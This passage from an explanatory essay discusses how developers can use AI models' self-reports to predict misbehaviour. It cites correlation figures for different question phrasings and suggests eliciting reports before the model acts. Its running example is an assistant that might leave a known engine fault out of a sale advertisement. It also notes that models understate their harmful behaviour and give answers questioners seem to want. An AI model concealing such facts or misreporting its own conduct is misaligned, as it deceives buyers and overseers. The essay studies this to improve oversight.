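A self-report can show what a model is able to recognise. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people, so explaining this to it again would probably not be enough. How a developer phrases the question also affects how useful the report is. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, asking a model which of two situations was more likely to make it misbehave gave a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking how often it would misbehave. The comparison probably worked better because the model did not have to state an incriminating figure about itself. Even so, a correlation of 0.22 is only strong enough to suggest which situations to investigate.

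An unflattering answer may deserve more attention than a flattering one, since models tend to understate their harmful behaviour. If the assistant says it would sometimes not mention the engine when a seller is short of money, a developer should test it with such sellers. The admission could be false, because a model may give the answer the questioner seems to want, but checking it takes little effort.

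Reports are also more useful when the model makes them before it acts, just as standards are more useful to Nora and to annotators when they are written down beforehand. If the assistant later leaves the engine out of the advertisement, a developer can compare the advertisement with what the assistant said before it saw the seller's instructions, rather than rely on its explanation. The early statement would still not prove that the assistant meant what it said.
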